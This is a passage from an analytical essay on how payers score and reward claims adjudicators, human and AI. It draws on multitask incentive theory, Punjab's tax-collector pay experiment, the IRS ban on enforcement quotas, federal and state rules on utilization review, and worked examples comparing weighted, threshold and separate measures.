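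Extra reviewers don't help if they all misread the rule the same way, or if the payer wrote the standard to suit its own decisions. The Board could have found such a problem by asking outside lawyers to judge a few hundred of its sampled cases by the court's standard. An insurer could do the same by sending some of its sampled denials, including ones that nobody appealed, to the independent reviewers who normally hear appeals.

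## Combining several scores, and laws on who may set them

Random re-review counts wrongful decisions, but a payer will also want to know how much its adjudicator saves, how long doctors wait and how patients fare. The payer then has to decide how much weight to give each measure. Economists have studied the same problem in jobs that combine several duties, some much easier to measure than others.

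### When weak incentives work best

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure curiosity. A teacher paid more for higher scores will probably spend more time on basic skills and less on encouraging curiosity.

If the measure has no random error, their formula for the best bonus on the measured task is

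bonus = B₁ − sB₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and s is the number of hours workers take from the unmeasured task for each hour they add to the measured one.

Suppose an hour of looking for invalid claims is worth $100, and an hour of looking for evidence that supports a claim is worth $80. If the two tasks don't compete for a reviewer's time, the best bonus for finding invalid claims is $100 an hour. If each extra hour takes half an hour from the search for supporting evidence, the best bonus falls to $60, and if it takes a full hour, to $20. If it takes a full hour and supporting evidence is worth $120 an hour, the formula gives −$20. Reviewers could easily avoid a penalty by finding fewer invalid claims, so the payer should offer no bonus at all. Measuring savings more accurately wouldn't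 help, because the problem is that the payer can't measure the search for supporting evidence.

Even a small bonus can do harm, as Holmstrom and Milgrom show with the example of a home builder. The builder will work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and is happy to divide them between speed and careful workmanship as the client wishes. If the client adds a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours spent on speed earn extra money, so the builder stops taking care. A client who considers careless work worthless is therefore better off paying only the flat fee. This result depends on the builder doing some good work without a bonus, which also seems a fair assumption about most doctors and nurses who review claims.

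Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An insurer could judge one team by the price savings it negotiates and have another team decide claims without a savings target.

The theory applies less to an AI adjudicator than to the company that builds it, because software doesn't choose how hard to work. A vendor has a limited number of engineers, and if the payer rewards only savings, the vendor will have them work on spotting claims to refuse rather than on finding overlooked test results that would justify approval.

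### Three pay schemes for tax collectors in Punjab

The closest experiment on combined scores involved property tax collectors in Pakistan. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (*Tax Farming Redux*, 2016) worked with Punjab's provincial government to randomly assign its 482 urban tax units, each run by a team of three, to a control group or one of three pay schemes. The experiment lasted two years, and some units joined in the second year.

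Punjab calculates the tax by formula from a property's size, location and use, so an outsider can work out the right amount. The researchers sent surveyors to about 12,000 randomly chosen properties, in effect rechecking a sample of the collectors' assessments.

- **Revenue** paid a team 20 to 40 percent of what it collected above a benchmark based on earlier years. At a rate of 30 percent, a team with a benchmark of 10 million rupees that collected 11 million would share 300,000.
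- **Revenue plus** used the same formula but also ranked units on taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments. Staff in the top third gained about three quarters of a basic salary, and those in the bottom third lost the same amount from their bonus. Nobody could lose any basic salary.
- **Flexible bonus** paid a fixed supplement, which a committee of senior officials raised or lowered by about three quarters of a salary. The committee could use its own judgement but chose to publish weights: 40 percent for growth in revenue, 25 for growth in the tax base, 15 for accuracy, 10 for a director's rating and 10 for satisfaction.

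The table compares each scheme with the control group in the second year. Satisfaction and inaccuracy run from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the government's net gain as a percentage of the bonuses it paid.

| Scheme | Revenue (log points) | Satisfaction | Inaccuracy | Return on bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +12.9 | −0.006 | +0.002 | 35% to 51% |
| Revenue plus | +9.3 | +0.029 | +0.028 | 14% to 28% |
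| Flexible bonus | +5.6 | −0.053 | −0.016 | −14% to 0% |

A gain of 12.9 log points is about 14 percent more revenue. The gain under the flexible bonus could be due to chance, as could most of the differences in satisfaction and accuracy. The schemes differed more clearly on tax due in the current year, which rose by 15.2, 8.1 and 3.5 log points. Assessments were, if anything, slightly less accurate under the scheme that added a reward for accuracy to the revenue formula. Rewarding satisfaction and accuracy therefore seems to have cost considerable revenue and achieved little.

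Paying for revenue alone reduced satisfaction only slightly, partly because the extra money came from few people. Across the three schemes, teams each added about 74 more properties to the tax rolls than control teams did, or roughly 3 percent of a unit's taxable properties. More than half of all newly listed properties dated from before the experiment, and the collectors had probably known about many of them. Most owners had no change in their tax bills to complain about.

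The typical property was also undertaxed, by about 19 percent on average. Collecting more, which was easy to measure, therefore tended to make assessments more accurate, which was not measured. In claims review, denying more claims improves accuracy only if the extra denials are of invalid claims. Punjab's collectors also worried that influential owners could have them transferred, a power that few patients have over a reviewer.

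Less reassuringly, owners in units with performance pay reported larger and more frequent bribes. They said the usual bribe for a property like theirs was 594 rupees, or about 32 percent, higher than owners in control units reported. The researchers asked about similar properties because few people would answer questions about their own bribes, so the exact amount is uncertain.

Performance pay can raise bribes because it makes collusion more expensive for the inspector. Suppose an owner owes 10,000 rupees in tax and offers an inspector a bribe to record none. An inspector who earns a 10 percent bonus on the tax collected would lose 1,000 rupees by agreeing, and so wants a bigger bribe. Some owners will then decide to pay the tax instead, which raises revenue. The others will pay the bigger bribe and still pay no tax.

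The scores for satisfaction and accuracy didn't prevent bribes from increasing. The effect on bribes was similar under all three schemes, and someone who has bribed their way to a lower tax bill may be quite satisfied. The researchers found the increase by asking a question that didn't affect anyone's pay. A payer should similarly track some burdens on patients and doctors, such as hours of paperwork, without rewarding anyone for the results.

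### The US ban on scoring tax staff by results

The United States has forbidden the IRS to score its staff by the money they bring in. The IRS had a policy against this from 1973, and a 1988 law made that policy binding for collection staff. In 1997, witnesses told a Senate committee that enforcement statistics were encouraging staff to take unnecessary and illegal action against taxpayers. Congress extended the ban to all employees in 1998.

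TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025) explains that the 1998 law bars managers from evaluating staff by enforcement results, such as dollars collected or property seized, or suggesting quotas for them. Managers can still ask whether an employee was right to seize property in a particular case. Every employee must also meet a standard of fair treatment of taxpayers, and supervisors must certify each quarter whether anyone has misused enforcement results.

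Bans like this are hard to enforce because managers can convey a target without writing it down. A few months after Congress passed the 1998 law, GAO's *IRS Personnel Administration* (1998) estimated that 9 percent of front-line staff had received a written evaluation that broke the IRS's revised guidelines. Yet 75 percent believed that enforcement results had affected their latest evaluation, and most of them cited what managers had told them in meetings or feedback sessions. Some evaluations mentioned permitted measures, such as the age of an employee's open cases, that staff could interpret as a proxy for how many cases they had closed.

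TIGTA found 12, 13 and 7 violations in fiscal years 2021, 2022 and 2023, and none in 2024. The 2024 result is weak evidence of compliance because inspectors looked at written evaluations in three units with only about a tenth of the staff covered by the ban.

The IRS replaced the old statistics with "balanced measures" of customer satisfaction, employee satisfaction and business results. According to IRS (2000), they were meant to shift attention from meeting numerical targets to achieving the agency's mission. The IRS had difficulty putting them into practice. Government Executive's *IRS told to fine-tune performance management system* (2002) reported GAO's finding that the duties in many job descriptions didn't relate directly to the agency's goals.

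Enforcement fell sharply after the 1998 law. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS Collection Performance* (2015) reports that levies, which take money from wages or bank accounts, dropped from 3.66 million in 1997 to 220,000 in 2000. Liens, which are legal claims on property, fell from 544,000 to 288,000. The amount collected from overdue tax debts stayed at about $29.9 billion. Between 2010 and 2014, levies fell by 45 percent while collections rose by 14 percent before adjusting for inflation. These figures suggest levy counts were a poor guide to how much money staff collected.

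This evidence can't isolate the effect of the ban on scoring, because the same law also made it harder to impose levies and gave taxpayers new ways to appeal. According to Government Executive's *IRS employees, fearing for jobs, slow collections* (1999), staff also held back because they feared losing their jobs if they pursued debts too aggressively. They may have replaced their old target with a new one, avoiding complaints.

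The law restricts how the IRS evaluates people, so an examiner can't have a dollar target, but it apparently allows one for the software that chooses the examiner's cases. Under the agency's earlier policy, officials could still use enforcement results to plan work and judge whole programmes, and the IRS has since measured a pilot audit-selection model by the tax assessed per hour.

### Federal rules on paying claims reviewers

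Health insurance has a similar ban. Regulations under the Affordable Care Act require most employer plans and individual insurers to protect the "independence and impartiality" of the people who decide claims. A plan may not hire, pay, promote or dismiss a claims adjudicator or medical expert according to how likely that person is to support denials. When the government issued the rule in 2010, it cited bonuses based on the number of denials as an example of what the rule prohibited.

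The ban doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth gave its case managers targets for length of stay. It also refers to decisions about individuals, so it doesn't clearly cover the fee an insurer pays a company such as EviCore. It covers software even less clearly, because software isn't hired or promoted. A patient's lawyer could argue that training a model to deny more claims breaks the general duty of impartiality. The insurer could reply that the doctors who sign the denials are impartial.

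The federal rule for Medicaid managed care is broader. Contracts must ensure that payments to individuals or entities (including vendors) conducting utilization management don't give them an incentive to deny, limit or discontinue medically necessary care. A fee for each denial that stands, like the one in WISeR, would be hard to reconcile with this rule, although a vendor could argue that it is paid only for refusing unnecessary care. The rule doesn't apply to WISeR itself, which operates in Original Medicare.

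### State laws on AI in utilization review

State laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 address AI directly, but they mainly regulate who makes the final decision. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed clinician can deny care on medical grounds. Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits using AI as the sole basis for such a denial. Since July 2026, Arizona's HB 2175 has required a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement.

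A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 815, goes further and bans automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". Regulators could apply the ban to software that writes a one-sided summary for the doctor, depending on how they interpret "partly".

None of these four laws specifies what a model may learn to predict or how a payer may reward its vendor. An insurer could tune its software to save money, have it approve some requests, and refer the rest to a doctor, who would make any denials. Changing the referral threshold would still change how many requests doctors deny.

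California comes closest to regulating the score itself. Insurers must periodically review and revise their tools "to maximize accuracy and reliability", and the state can inspect those tools. Under that standard, an insurer would struggle to defend a model tuned to save money. But the law doesn't say how to measure accuracy, so an insurer might compare the model with its own past decisions. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, or to Medicare Advantage plans.

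A law aimed at the score would need to cover the training target, the threshold for human review and the vendor's fee. It could follow the IRS's certificates by requiring an executive to declare each quarter that savings had not influenced any of the three. The regulator would have to check these declarations against records of threshold changes and contracts, because self-certification at the IRS led to few confirmed violations. According to GAO, IRS directors filed 368 certificates for 1996 and 1997, which led to only four.

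### A weighted sum

A payer that wants to keep savings in the score could subtract a charge, F, for each wrongful denial. Suppose a perfect re-review finds all of them in the worked example with 200 claims of $1,000. A denial then adds

c(1 − ar) − Fp

to the score on average, where p is the probability that the claim meets the rules and ar is the probability that an appeal reverses the denial. As before, half the claimants appeal 30 percent of denials and half appeal 5 percent.

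| Charge per wrongful denial | Claims denied | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|
| Below $800 | All 200 | 160 |
| $800 to $1,010 | All 100 from people who rarely appeal, and 20 weak claims from the others | 84 |
| $1,010 to $3,800 | The 40 weak claims | 8 |

Lowering the charge from $1,050 to $950 would raise wrongful denials from 8 to 84. Someone who wanted more savings could therefore get them by changing the weights slightly, without altering the model. With a charge above $3,800, the adjudicator would instead start approving weak claims.

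With a weighted sum, good results on one measure can make up for bad results on another. Under the weights in Punjab's flexible bonus, a team that lost 20 points on satisfaction could recover by gaining 5 on revenue, if every measure ran from 0 to 100. The weights can also be misleading when measures overlap. Adding one property to the tax rolls could raise both revenue and the tax base, which together made up 65 percent of the score.

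Medicare's Star Ratings also average many measures, so a plan can offset a poor result on one of them. WISeR multiplies its scores instead of adding them, but a vendor can still make up for a low multiplier for quality with extra denials.

### A minimum standard

The payer could instead count savings only if the adjudicator passes an accuracy test, such as wrongly denying no more than 10 percent of valid claims.

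The adjudicator still gains nothing by doing better than the limit. In the worked example, a 10 percent limit allows 16 wrongful denials among 160 valid claims, and denying the 40 weak claims accounts for eight of them. An adjudicator tuned to savings would also deny about eight strong claims. These would come from people who rarely appeal, because each of those denials saves $960 on average, compared with $760 in the other group. A 5 percent limit would prevent these extra denials. The payer could also apply the limit separately to different groups of patients, if it knows which groups are at risk.

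A payer can also pass by luck. If the limit is 5 percent, an adjudicator that wrongly denies 6 percent of valid claims would still pass nearly a quarter of the time when tested on a random sample of 400 valid claims. Requiring the whole margin of error to fall below the limit would make this much less likely, but good adjudicators would then need larger samples to show that they meet the limit.

Standards can also become a formality. Under the IRS's minimum standard for fairness, staff who don't treat taxpayers fairly aren't supposed to keep their jobs. But in 29 of 142 files that TIGTA sampled, the form telling an employee about the standard was missing or improperly signed. Managers had also rated six employees "Not Applicable" on fairness.

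### Separate measures

A payer could also report savings, wrongful denials, delays and patients' health separately, without combining them into one score. A bad result on one measure then stays visible, and nobody has to decide how many dollars a wrongful denial is worth.

Managers still have to make that choice when the measures conflict, and may do so privately. The IRS survey suggests that staff quickly learn from conversations which measure counts. A payer can also publicise whichever figure looks best that year. Publishing the same measures every year, using a regulator's definitions, would make that harder.

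A developer can't train the software on separate measures alone, because training needs a rule for choosing between outcomes. The developer could train it to decide claims correctly under the coverage rules and leave savings to the people who write those rules. The rule writers could still save money by narrowing coverage, but a change in the rules is easier to see than a change in a model's threshold, and members can object to it before it leads to refused claims.
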